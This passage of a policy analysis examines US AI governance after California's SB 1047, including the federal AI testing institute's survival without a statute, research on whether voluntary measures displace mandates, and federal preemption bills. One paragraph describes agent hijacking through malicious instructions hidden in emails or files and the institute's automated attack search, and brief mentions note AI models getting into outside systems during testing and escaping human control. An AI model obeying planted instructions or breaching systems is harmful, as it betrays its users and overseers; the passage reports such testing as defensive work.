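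### What the record can and can't settle

Leicht mostly asked how the years after 2024 would have gone if Newsom had signed SB 1047. An advocate deciding whether to start a similar campaign needs to know how they would have gone if Wiener had never introduced the bill. Nobody can observe either outcome. Leicht noted that the fight would have hardened opinions on both sides whether or not Newsom signed the bill. The campaign could therefore have caused lasting opposition even if the bill had become law.

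The later state laws have several possible explanations. SB 1047 may have helped by giving legislators a text to trim and advocates some practice. It may also have alerted the industry early, so that SB 53 came out weaker than a bill with no predecessor would have. Or it may have mattered little, because models kept improving and legislators would have acted by 2025 anyway. Newsom asked for expert advice while explaining his veto of SB 1047, which supports the view that the bill helped.

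The political spending is just as hard to attribute to SB 1047. Leading the Future started less than a year after the veto, when California and New York were both considering new bills, so SB 1047 may have helped to provoke it. But its founders copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that had spent heavily on the 2024 elections, and hired one of Fairshake's strategists. Wealthy AI investors already had a tested model to follow, and serious rules proposed in any state would have given them a reason to use it.

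Comparing states doesn't help, because legislators in all of them had heard of California's SB 1047. The companies and advocacy groups operate nationally, and legislators borrow from each other's bills, so the fight in California could also have affected the outcome in New York or Utah.

Several binding state laws followed within two years of the veto, so it didn't end the prospects for such laws. The October 2024 letter shows that the campaign for SB 1047 didn't destroy cooperation on the institute either. But a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed. For example, a company might have signed the letter but told its lobbyists not to spend much time on it.

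Any serious harm that SB 1047 did to codification should be clearest in late 2024, when Congress was deciding what to do with both bills and the California fight was still fresh. The best-documented resistance came from Ted Cruz, who would have had the same objections to Biden's executive order and NIST's work even without SB 1047.

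## Whether a statute would protect the institute

Supporters of the two codification bills had warned mainly that a new president could eliminate an institute that had no statute. Congress let both bills expire at the end of 2024, so Trump's return to office tested that warning. The Commerce Department had created the institute to help carry out Biden's executive order on AI, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). When Trump revoked the order, the institute lost its original justification.

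On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute and gave it a new mission, but kept it open within NIST. Supporters of codification had been right that officials could change the institute without Congress, though any prediction that they would close it was wrong.

### The mission before and after

The institute published its first strategic vision in May 2024. According to NIST, its two principles were that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and that AI safety depends on science. The table compares this vision with the Department of Commerce's statement of June 2025. The 2024 column is based on summaries by ANSI (*Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, 2024), Digital Policy Alert (*Adopted Strategic Vision for Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (AISI)*) and ARC Advisory Group.

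| | May 2024 | June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main aim | Advance the science, practice and adoption of AI safety | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI |
| Risks | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable" national security risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Testing | Test advanced models to find and assess new risks | Test for capabilities that may threaten national security, under voluntary agreements |
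| Guidelines | How to assess and reduce risks | How to measure and improve security, with help for industry on voluntary standards |
| Adversaries' AI | Not among the three main goals | Compare it with American AI and look for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Coordination | Support institutions and communities that work on AI safety | Work with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
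| Work abroad | Cooperate with a global network of safety institutes | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and secure American dominance of standards |

Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute's standards had always been voluntary, so this promise changed little, and the institute went on testing advanced models and writing guidelines.

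Brad Carson of ARI welcomed the change as a continuation of the core mission. Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Which view seems right depends on the risk, since advocates lost little on AI-assisted weapons but a good deal on individual rights. The 2025 list of risks also leaves out AI systems that escape human control, which became a much more prominent worry after the Hugging Face attack a year later. The words "such as" would still let the institute work on that risk.

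The institute's priorities kept shifting without another public announcement on that scale. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the institute: spreading the use of AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Dangerous capabilities are not on the list, although the briefing later describes tests for cyber, chemical and biological risks. The second renaming, in the autumn of 2026, changed less. The mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is nearly identical to Lutnick's, with "SI" in place of "AI".

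### What the institute did without a statute

The institute's agreements with developers outlasted the change of president. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed theirs in August 2024, and the institute soon tested models with its British counterpart before their release. Under such agreements, a company waives its terms of service so that testers can try to get past a model's safeguards, and the institute shares the results with the company in confidence.

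The earlier agreements survived under the new administration, but by May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed up, NIST had renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's instructions and the president's AI Action Plan.

The institute also found new partners. It agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the federal government, work out how to evaluate AI systems for federal agencies. It had research or data agreements with METR, RAND, SecureBio and several universities, and its consortium had grown from about 280 members to more than 290. It led a task force on national security testing that included the Pentagon, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health.

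The institute's best-known published work under Trump concerned Chinese models. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for evaluations of these models, including whether they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The institute compared several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones and considered the consequences for national security, as MeriTalk reported. It evaluated a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in April 2026.

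Some of the institute's research was useful regardless of which country a model came from. AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) can follow malicious instructions hidden in an email or file, a problem known as agent hijacking. The institute built a copy of an office software suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files and tested whether attackers could hijack agents there. It later automated the attacks with a search program that repeatedly changes the most successful ones to strengthen them. With this program, the institute found strong attacks against leading models and found that Chinese models were much more vulnerable.

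Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press that there was still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act. A tester who checks only that an agent has booked the right flight, for example, can miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

The institute did all this without a statute, so it didn't need one to recruit partners or do technical work. But much of what it published suited an administration that wanted to compete with China. In late November 2026, five months after officials reportedly told it to stop publishing reviews, its home page still listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, as news.

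### The June 2026 executive order

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary system for government access to advanced models, but it gave the institute only a minor role. An earlier draft would have let developers give the government access to a model up to 90 days before other trusted partners received it. Trump cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked the text. According to PBS, he told reporters that he did not want to "get in the way of" the American lead in AI.

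The final order cut the period to 30 days but kept the draft's disclaimer about mandatory licensing, as Tech Policy Press noted. The order applies to models with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. A model that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the framework. The institute could still test such a model under its own agreements if the developer was willing.

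The order gave the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA until 1 August to design the framework in consultation with other officials, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) also lists NIST among the agencies assigned work, but the NSA's director decides which models the framework covers. The institute has some role in the framework, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The White House has not released the framework, so outsiders can't tell how large that role is.

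A statute would probably have made little difference here. The House's 2026 codification bill would include the institute's director in White House discussions of AI policy, but a president could still put the NSA in charge of a testing programme. The next president can also revoke the order on the first day, so it is no more permanent than Biden's was.

### Who runs the institute now

Chris Fall resigned as the institute's director in July 2026 after three months, and NIST director Arvind Raman has also been the institute's acting director since then, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Andrew Kane was the institute's chief of staff in March. NIST's briefing that month doesn't give the number of employees. The Associated Press mentioned departures in November.

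Control of the institute has been moving towards the White House. Around April 2026 Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the White House science official, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage it with him. In October the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed the planned move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. CNA relayed this account from The Information, a technology news site.

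Critics told the Associated Press that the administration might alter or withhold the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. Both could happen. Staff inside the White House might have had more say when the government blocked two Anthropic models earlier in the year, but they would also find it harder to publish a result that embarrassed the officials they worked for.

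### What the bills would protect

A statute might protect the institute's existence, its mission or its money. Of these, the bills best protect its existence. Under the House bill that the Science Committee approved in June 2026, a Commerce Secretary who refused to have an institute would break the law.

Even a statute would not fully protect the institute. The Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development in 2025, even though Congress had established it by statute. The House bill's authorization would also end after five years. If Trump signed the bill in March 2027, it would cover the change of president in January 2029 but run out in March 2032, before the next one. The 2024 Senate bill had no end date and would have been stronger in this respect. Under H.R. 8516, the other House bill, Congress could leave the law in place and still end the institute by withholding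 its funding.

The bills protect the mission less well. The June bill would require the director to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and a president could not lawfully cancel that duty. But a hostile administration could still:

- leave an acting director in charge, or choose a permanent one who thought the tests were unnecessary
- have staff spend most of their time on Chinese models, which the bill would also require them to evaluate
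- neglect the voluntary agreements, so that testers saw fewer American models before release
- classify the results or decline to publish them
- send the most experienced staff to work elsewhere in government.

An official could do several of these things while claiming to follow the law. Congress could complain, hold hearings or cut other parts of the department's budget, but it can already do that without the statute.

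A statute might not have preserved the old mission either. The House's 2024 bill dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name nine months before Lutnick did. If Congress now wrote the narrower mission into law, a later administration might need another act of Congress to change the institute's duties.

### The money

Congress can fund an office it has not established by statute, as it did with the institute for fiscal 2026. But it provided "up to" $10 million, which sets only a maximum. To stop an administration from spending less, Congress could write "not less than" instead.

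The $20 million a year in the June 2026 House bill would total $120 million by 2032. The draft Great American AI Act, which would also limit state AI laws, would authorize $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop, or $300 million in half the time.

Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the June bill, thinks its figure is too low. Roll Call reports that the amendment he withdrew in committee would have raised it to $100 million, though he acknowledged that nobody could yet say exactly how much the institute needed. He has also said the institute probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* page.

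These amounts would pay for different institutes. If each employee costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and office space, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. With $20 million, the institute could hire 60 people and have $5 million for everything else. That would be within the range Tsalidis and Klein had in mind, if the money arrived.

The institute might not receive the money a statute authorizes, because the House Science Committee can propose only the authorization. The appropriations committees divide a limited total among many programmes each year and can give any of them less than the authorized amount. If Congress authorized $20 million for 2028 but appropriated $8 million, the institute would have $8 million.

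An authorization still makes the yearly funding request easier to defend. House rules discourage spending on programmes that lack one, although Congress often waives them. An authorization also gives supporters a figure to cite when an administration proposes a smaller budget.

A hostile administration could ask Congress to give the institute no money, or to cancel money already provided, but Congress could refuse either request. Advocates who worry mainly about the budget might therefore do better to ask appropriators for a guaranteed minimum of funding, and could combine it with a duty to report to Congress. They would have to win the minimum again every year, but they wouldn't need to wait for a codification bill.

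### Why the institute survived

The most likely explanation is that the Trump administration found the institute useful. Officials wanted to know how American models compared with Chinese ones and to give companies one main contact in government. The AI Action Plan named NIST in over 25 of its more than 90 recommendations. Kratsios told Congress in July 2026 that the institute would benefit from more resources.

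Other influences may have helped keep the institute open. Large AI companies had asked Congress to authorize it, and members of both parties had sponsored bills for it, so closing it would have annoyed people the administration needed. It's hard to separate these influences from the administration's own interest, because officials have not explained in detail why they kept it.

Executive interest also explains the setbacks of 2026 better than the lack of a statute does. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, thinks the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy. An administration with that view could value the institute's tests but see little use in its public reports. It would want the testers close to the White House, and a law that only established the institute would not stop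 it from moving them there.

Supporters of codification can fairly reply that the institute having survived one change of president doesn't prove much. Even if it had a one in four chance of closing each time the presidency changed hands, it would survive a given change three times out of four. The next president takes office in January 2029 and may care less about competition with China, or may want to give all the testing to the NSA. If the institute closed, the government could lose staff and working relationships with companies that took years to build. Even if a statute did nothing else, it would make closure less likely.

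The institute's worst losses so far have been its public reports and stable leadership, and the current bills would do little to protect either. Advocates could ask for narrower provisions, such as deadlines for sending test results to congressional committees and publishing unclassified summaries. Senator Budd's letter asking the White House to let publication resume suggests that at least one Republican might support a publication deadline.

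## Whether voluntary measures weaken support for binding ones

A statute that secured the institute could still set back the campaign for mandates if legislators then felt they had dealt with AI. Social scientists have studied this possibility in other fields, mostly environmental policy. **Displacement** occurs when a mild measure reduces support for a stricter one. Voters and legislators may decide that the mild measure is enough, or opponents may cite it as a reason to reject the stricter one. **Sequencing** occurs when a mild measure makes a stricter one easier to pass later, by giving officials skills and data and creating groups that want the policy to go further.

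Writing the institute into law could weaken support for binding requirements or strengthen it. A senator who has voted to make the institute permanent might tell worried constituents that Congress has acted, or might read its test results and decide that companies shouldn't be free to ignore them.

### Experiments on displacement

Companies sometimes adopt voluntary limits in the hope of avoiding a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) used experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials to test whether this works. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

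This result is more useful here than a survey of the public would be because it comes from activists and officials. The researchers reached the activists with help from Audubon, a bird conservation group, and activists are presumably hard to satisfy with half-measures. But companies ran these programmes, whereas the institute is part of the government. The closest parallel is the testing agreements that companies have signed with the institute. Most large American developers had signed one by May 2026, so the industry was fairly close to full participation.

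A mild measure might also postpone a strict one without replacing it. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical paper in the Review of Economic Studies, models companies that can regulate themselves, activists who can boycott them and a regulator that can step in. In this model, self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Advocates who asked only whether a mandate eventually passed would overlook the harm done during the delay.

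In six survey experiments published in 2019, three behavioural scientists found that offering people a mild policy reduced their support for a strict one. In most of the experiments, the mild policy was a green-energy default, under which electricity companies would sign customers up for renewable power unless they opted out. The strict policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Participants imagined that they were policymakers and decided whether to adopt the tax. Some were also offered the default and could choose both. In later experiments, the researchers varied which policy people considered first and added a second pair of policies about retirement.

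| Policies and participants | Support for the strict policy when it was alone or came first | Support when the mild policy was also available or came first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carbon tax and green-energy default, 201 people online | 70% | 55% |
| Carbon tax (with its costs stressed) and green-energy default, 402 people online | 45% | 26% |
| Carbon tax (with its costs stressed) and retirement-savings default, 400 people online | 44% | 44% |
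| Higher social security tax and retirement-savings default, 401 people online | 59% | 41% |
| Carbon tax and green-energy default, 321 graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |

Support for the carbon tax fell only when the milder policy addressed the same problem. The retirement default left support unchanged, so people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies. The result for the policy graduates is striking because more than half of them had worked in roles that influenced public policy.

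In an experiment with 800 people, support for the tax fell by about eight percentage points whether or not the researchers stressed its costs, but neither drop was statistically significant. A ten-point drop in the policy graduates' support for the social security tax was not significant either.

In the last experiment, two messages kept the default from displacing support for the carbon tax. Support for the tax was 70 percent among people who considered it first and 60 percent among those who considered the default first. It was 72 percent when the researchers told people that the default would have only a small effect on emissions, and 73 percent when they pointed out that the tax revenue could lower other taxes. Neither message noticeably reduced support for the default.

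Advocates could copy the first message by telling legislators plainly that voluntary testing can't stop a dangerous release. But they might lose some of the institute's supporters, who like it because it is voluntary. For example, no large AI company signed the blunter letter that safety groups sent Congress in November 2024.

The order of the questions affected support only for the strict policy, the carbon tax. People who considered the tax first supported the green-energy default about as much as everyone else did. If legislators react the same way, advocates could raise mandates first without losing much support for the institute, but raising the institute first might reduce support for mandates.

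This comparison is limited because the choices were hypothetical and participants would have paid the carbon tax themselves, which gave them a personal reason to prefer an easy alternative. A mandate on AI developers would cost most voters very little directly. Legislators who hear from those developers every week may have more reason than voters to prefer an easy alternative, as the participants did.

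### Climate policies that tightened over time

Some places have moved from mild climate policies to strict ones. In *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, Meckling, Sterner and Wagner point out that most policies to promote clean technology came before any direct price on carbon. They argue that this order helped California and the European Union overcome political resistance by creating businesses with an interest in cutting emissions and making the necessary technology cheaper.

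Suppose a government subsidises solar panels. The companies that make and install them grow, and they now have money at stake in further climate policy. Panels also become cheaper, so a later carbon tax costs households less. According to Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step*, the political scientist Nina Kelsey calls this a "green spiral", because a growing industry supports stricter policy, which in turn helps the industry grow.

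*Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) developed this into a general model, using Germany and California as examples. *What stands in the way becomes the way* (2018), a Legal Planet piece by one of the co-authors, describes the method. A government works out what will later block a stricter policy, such as a fear that other countries will benefit without paying, and chooses its early policies to remove those obstacles. On this account, a mild policy leads to a strict one only if someone designs it to.

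This research is about real laws, an advantage over survey experiments. But California, Germany and the European Union are leaders in climate policy, so studying them can't show how many mild policies elsewhere stayed mild. Pahle and colleagues used their examples to illustrate the model, not to test it. Researchers who later applied the model to the EU's carbon market still considered its practical importance an open question.

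Meckling and colleagues warn that even in successful sequences, businesses may capture too much of the public money, and early choices may become hard to change (**lock-in**). A solar company that helped win the first subsidy may fight to keep it after it has served its purpose.

### What the institute could contribute to a later mandate

As those who would codify first argue, the institute could provide the skills and data that sequencing needs, but it is less clear that it would create new supporters of binding requirements. Solar companies earn more when climate policy tightens, but few organisations would earn more if the government made AI testing compulsory. Private auditors and testing companies might, but a federal office that does its own tests for free doesn't obviously help them grow and may even compete with them.

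The House codification bill is a clear example of lock-in. It would make the institute permanent and also ban using the information companies volunteer to regulate them, so a future regulator could not use some of the institute's evidence.

The case for displacement is also weaker because the institute already exists. The experiments compared people who had a mild policy available with people who did not, but opponents of mandates can point to the institute whether or not Congress passes a statute. Codification would mainly give legislators the chance to claim that they had passed an AI safety law. That could still reduce their interest in a second one, but probably by less than the experiments suggest.

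### The argument against SB 1047 in 2024

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but endorsed three U.S. Senate bills, including the one to write the institute into law. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, wrote that the company had "consistently supported the mission of the institute", according to IT Brief New Zealand.

On 21 August OpenAI (2024) wrote to Scott Wiener to oppose his California AI safety bill, and stressed that it supported federal regulation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wanted a "clear federal framework" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024) rather than "a patchwork of state laws" (OODA Loop, *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress*). Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill.

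Congress was not close to passing a framework with binding duties. The law firm Mintz wrote in a 2024 newsletter, *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills*, that even the voluntary bill to codify the institute was unlikely to pass that session. OpenAI was in effect asking California to give up a binding law in favour of a federal one that Congress had not passed.

This is consistent with displacement, but it is weak evidence for it. Kwon's argument was about which government should regulate. A company that expected SB 1047 to be costly could have made the same argument even if the institute had never existed.

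The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's main business lobby, relied more directly on existing federal work. The day after OpenAI's letter, the Chamber asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill, partly because it would "duplicate the federal efforts". In a letter about SB 1047 to the speaker of the California Assembly, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, members of Congress also cited the progress that NIST and other agencies had made in understanding the risks of AI. NIST's main contribution was a voluntary risk management framework.

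Opponents presented voluntary federal work as an alternative to a mandate, but there is little evidence that this argument decided the outcome. The California legislature passed the bill anyway, and Newsom's three main objections did not include duplication of federal work.

### OpenAI's call for binding rules in 2026

Two years later, in July 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for a federal law that would require independent audits, incident reports, strong security and whistleblower protections. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), he also said the institute should have a central role in federal testing. But he warned states against "policy creep" and thought they should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

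In August OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). On 9 September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that AI-accelerated research required "more than voluntary commitments" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He also endorsed four more California bills, some of which the company had not backed before.

OpenAI accepted binding rules after two years of working with the institute, which it would have had little reason to do if voluntary testing satisfied everyone involved. Its change of position shows that a company can support a voluntary institute and later accept binding rules.

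But it doesn't show that the institute caused the change. Lehane said that OpenAI had reconsidered the California bills because of a recent jump in capabilities. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Star, linked the wider demand for regulation to incidents in which AI models got into outside systems during testing. Both explanations would still hold if the institute had closed in 2025.

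State laws provide better evidence that one measure can lead to another. Lehane uses "reverse federalism" to describe states passing similar laws that gradually become a national standard Congress can adopt. A company that already files incident reports in California loses little if Congress requires them nationwide, and it gains if its rivals have to file them too.

Two of the California bills he endorsed could also create the kind of supporters that solar subsidies did. SB 813 would set up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors. These assessors and auditors would stand to gain from a federal audit requirement.

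The first step in this sequence was a binding law with modest duties, not a voluntary institute. The sequence therefore supports starting with small mandates more than it supports codifying a voluntary institute first.

It is also uncertain how much OpenAI's support is worth. In September, Lehane named four California bills but no federal one, and promised only to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". An expert quoted in Fortune thought preventing a catastrophe might be only part of the company's motive for wanting more rules in California. OpenAI was also preparing to go public, and investors may prefer one predictable national law.

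The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* also gives a slightly misleading list of what OpenAI wanted. The list includes compulsory alignment evaluations before deployment, which check whether a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In his post, Lehane described such a check only as something OpenAI had introduced for its own model, Astra, though he did ask for a legal duty to monitor models for this kind of behaviour.

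Lehane also wanted AI companies to start writing voluntary standards at once, "with or without government support". He said these would add to mandatory rules, not replace them. However, experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that a voluntary programme can weaken demand for regulation even if its organisers don't intend it to.

### The White House accord

The same month, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, with no fines for breaking it. It looks like the kind of measure that could displace binding rules, since the president can present the companies' promise of restraint as an answer to public worry.

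The accord hasn't stopped legislators from proposing mandates. Gottheimer and Lawler introduced their bill for compulsory reviews in November. However, Gottheimer had already criticized voluntary testing, so he was unlikely to find the accord sufficient. Undecided members would be a better test of whether the accord weakens support for mandates, but they leave little public record until a bill comes to a vote.

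The six companies are also only part of the industry, and Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect when every company participated. A legislator can still ask what would restrain a developer that didn't sign.

Trump had already ruled out mandatory licensing in his June executive order, so he didn't need the accord as a reason to oppose binding rules. If a mandate fails in the next Congress, that would therefore be weak evidence that the accord reduced support for it. It would be stronger evidence if lobbyists started citing the accord against particular bills, as the Chamber of Commerce cited federal efforts against SB 1047.

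### The British record

Britain has gone further than the United States with a voluntary institute but still has no binding law on frontier AI. The government founded its institute in November 2023. In 2024 the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, and then won the general election. The government's September 2026 update on its AI work included no frontier AI bill.

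An advocate who worries about displacement could reasonably point to this delay. A British government with a large majority in the House of Commons can usually pass the bills it wants, so the delay probably reflects the government's own priorities more than a similar one in Congress would. A respected institute with access to new models makes it easier for ministers to argue that they can wait.

But Labour made its promise after the institute had opened, so the institute's existence had not persuaded the party that binding rules were unnecessary. Ministers may have put off a bill for reasons that would have applied without an institute, such as fear of losing investment or reluctance to regulate American companies before the United States did.

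The British case counts at least as much against the expectation that a strong institute will lead to a mandate. Britain's institute started with much more money than its American counterpart, but after almost three years its work had not led to a bill. Sequencing can take longer than that, but Pahle and colleagues would expect a government to design the first step around the obstacles to the next one, and the American codification bills do little of this. Congress could require the study of the institute's authority that the House bill makes optional, and set a deadline for it. The department would then at least have to tell legislators whether voluntary testing was enough.

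## Federal bills that pair the institute with limits on state law

A voluntary institute might weaken support for binding rules, but a federal law can also block those rules directly. The House bill that would only establish the institute leaves state mandates almost unchanged. It limits states only by barring them from regulating a company using information it volunteered. A bill that both established the institute and overrode state AI laws could remove more binding duties than it added.

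Companies that operate nationally understandably want a single set of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on CCIA's assumptions. Only California and New York passed frontier safety laws in 2025, so most of the 131 laws have little to do with the mandates that safety advocates want.

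### Earlier attempts to override state laws

Congress first considered overriding state AI laws without replacing them. A 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on such laws, which the Senate removed on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then tried to attach preemption to the defence policy bill for fiscal 2026 and failed again, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

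President Trump then tried without Congress. His Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 assigned a Justice Department task force to contest these laws. It also cut off part of a federal broadband fund for any state whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". A president can't repeal a state law, so the order's effect depended on judges and on how much states wanted the money. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. By June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

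On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". States kept legislating, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that CCIA had asked him to veto.

Safety advocates had little reason to support any of these attempts, which offered them almost nothing in return for limits on state law. The bills that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote in the summer of 2026 were harder to dismiss because they included binding federal duties.

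### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan released their draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026, supported by two more House members from each party. Under the draft, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Every six months it would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private body with a federal licence to assess AI developers. The verifier would check whether the company was following its plan and whether the plan was good enough.

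Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue would have to publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents within 15 days. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation.

These duties go further than SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, which require no yearly outside audit and have much lower maximum fines. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that analysts at the law firm DLA Piper thought the draft drew on the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. If they are right, the state mandates gave Congress a text to build on, which supports the view that advocates should pursue mandates first.

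The draft would also have changed the institute's job by having it license the verifiers, review their findings and refer violations to the Attorney General. The institute could have charged verifiers and large developers fees and spent the money without waiting for an appropriation.

The draft also repeated the rule against using volunteered information for regulation, and this could have undermined the work. The rule covered whatever a "covered entity" gave the institute as part of the institute's duties, which include receiving audit results, and the definition of a covered entity seems broad enough to include the verifiers. A developer could therefore have argued that nobody could use a damaging audit report against it. A court might well have rejected this argument, since the draft also required the institute to refer violations for enforcement, but companies could still have litigated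 the conflict.

In return, states could not "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The saving clauses, which list what a law does not override, protected three things:

- state laws of general application, and the right to sue for damages under common law
- state rules on what happens once a company has released a model, including how people use it
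- the powers that the draft itself gave to state officials, such as the right of state attorneys general to receive incident reports and sue developers.

The ban was still broad because it applied to models of any size and to laws that had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Saxena reports that Trahan's office named two California laws the ban would cover. One, AB 2013, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The federal reports on new models would not have had to include such summaries, so Californians would have lost that information.

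The ban would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. The audit and transparency rules and the section establishing the institute would have expired at the same time. Advocates who wanted a permanent institute would have gotten one guaranteed for less time than the five years in the Science Committee's bill.

The duties would also have started later than the ban. Large developers would have had up to a year to publish their plans and hire verifiers, but the draft set no delay for preemption, so states could have lost their power over AI development the day it was enacted. If a company had taken the full year to publish its plan, the federal duty to have one would have applied for only two of the three years.

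### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors split up the draft because, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. They introduced the frontier rules on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The table compares the act with the June draft, using the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

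| | Great American AI Act draft (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Outside checks | Licensed verifiers, every six months | Yearly compliance audits for large developers, plus licensed verifiers for the very largest |
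| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Government power to stop a model | Only through a court order to comply with the law | The Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| Who would run the system | The institute | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| State rules it would block | All laws specifically about AI development | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
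| When the block would end | After three years | No end date |

The FRONTIER Act was stronger than the June draft in most respects. The June draft let a company choose much of what went into its risk plan, subject to any rules the Commerce Department chose to write. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to set minimum standards for these plans within 180 days. It would also cover companies that had spent heavily on AI but had little revenue. A developer with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would count as large, although it would be exempt from Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act.

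The Commerce Secretary's power to stop a model would have limits meant to prevent improvised decisions like the one the White House made about Anthropic's models. A first order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on fresh evidence. The developer could ask for a hearing and then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the Secretary refused to act.

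Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas listed in the table. States could still apply their general laws, protect minors, regulate companies that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. The clause would probably leave AB 2013 in force, because a summary of training data is not mainly a disclosure about catastrophic risk. It would probably also leave state whistleblower laws in force, which matters more because the bill has no whistleblower protections of its own.

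The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean that existing state laws stay in force and states only lose the power to add to them. But Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all already law, as examples of the laws the clause was aimed at. A company could cite the summary to argue that it no longer had to obey those three laws.

This uncertainty matters because the federal duties would again start later than preemption. If the bill had become law on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary would have had until 28 August to set up a way to report incidents. Companies that were already large would have had until 1 March 2028 to publish plans and complete a first audit. The very largest companies would not have needed a licensed verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for clients. An administration that disliked the law could delay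 that first licence indefinitely, and states could not pass their own audit requirement in the meantime.

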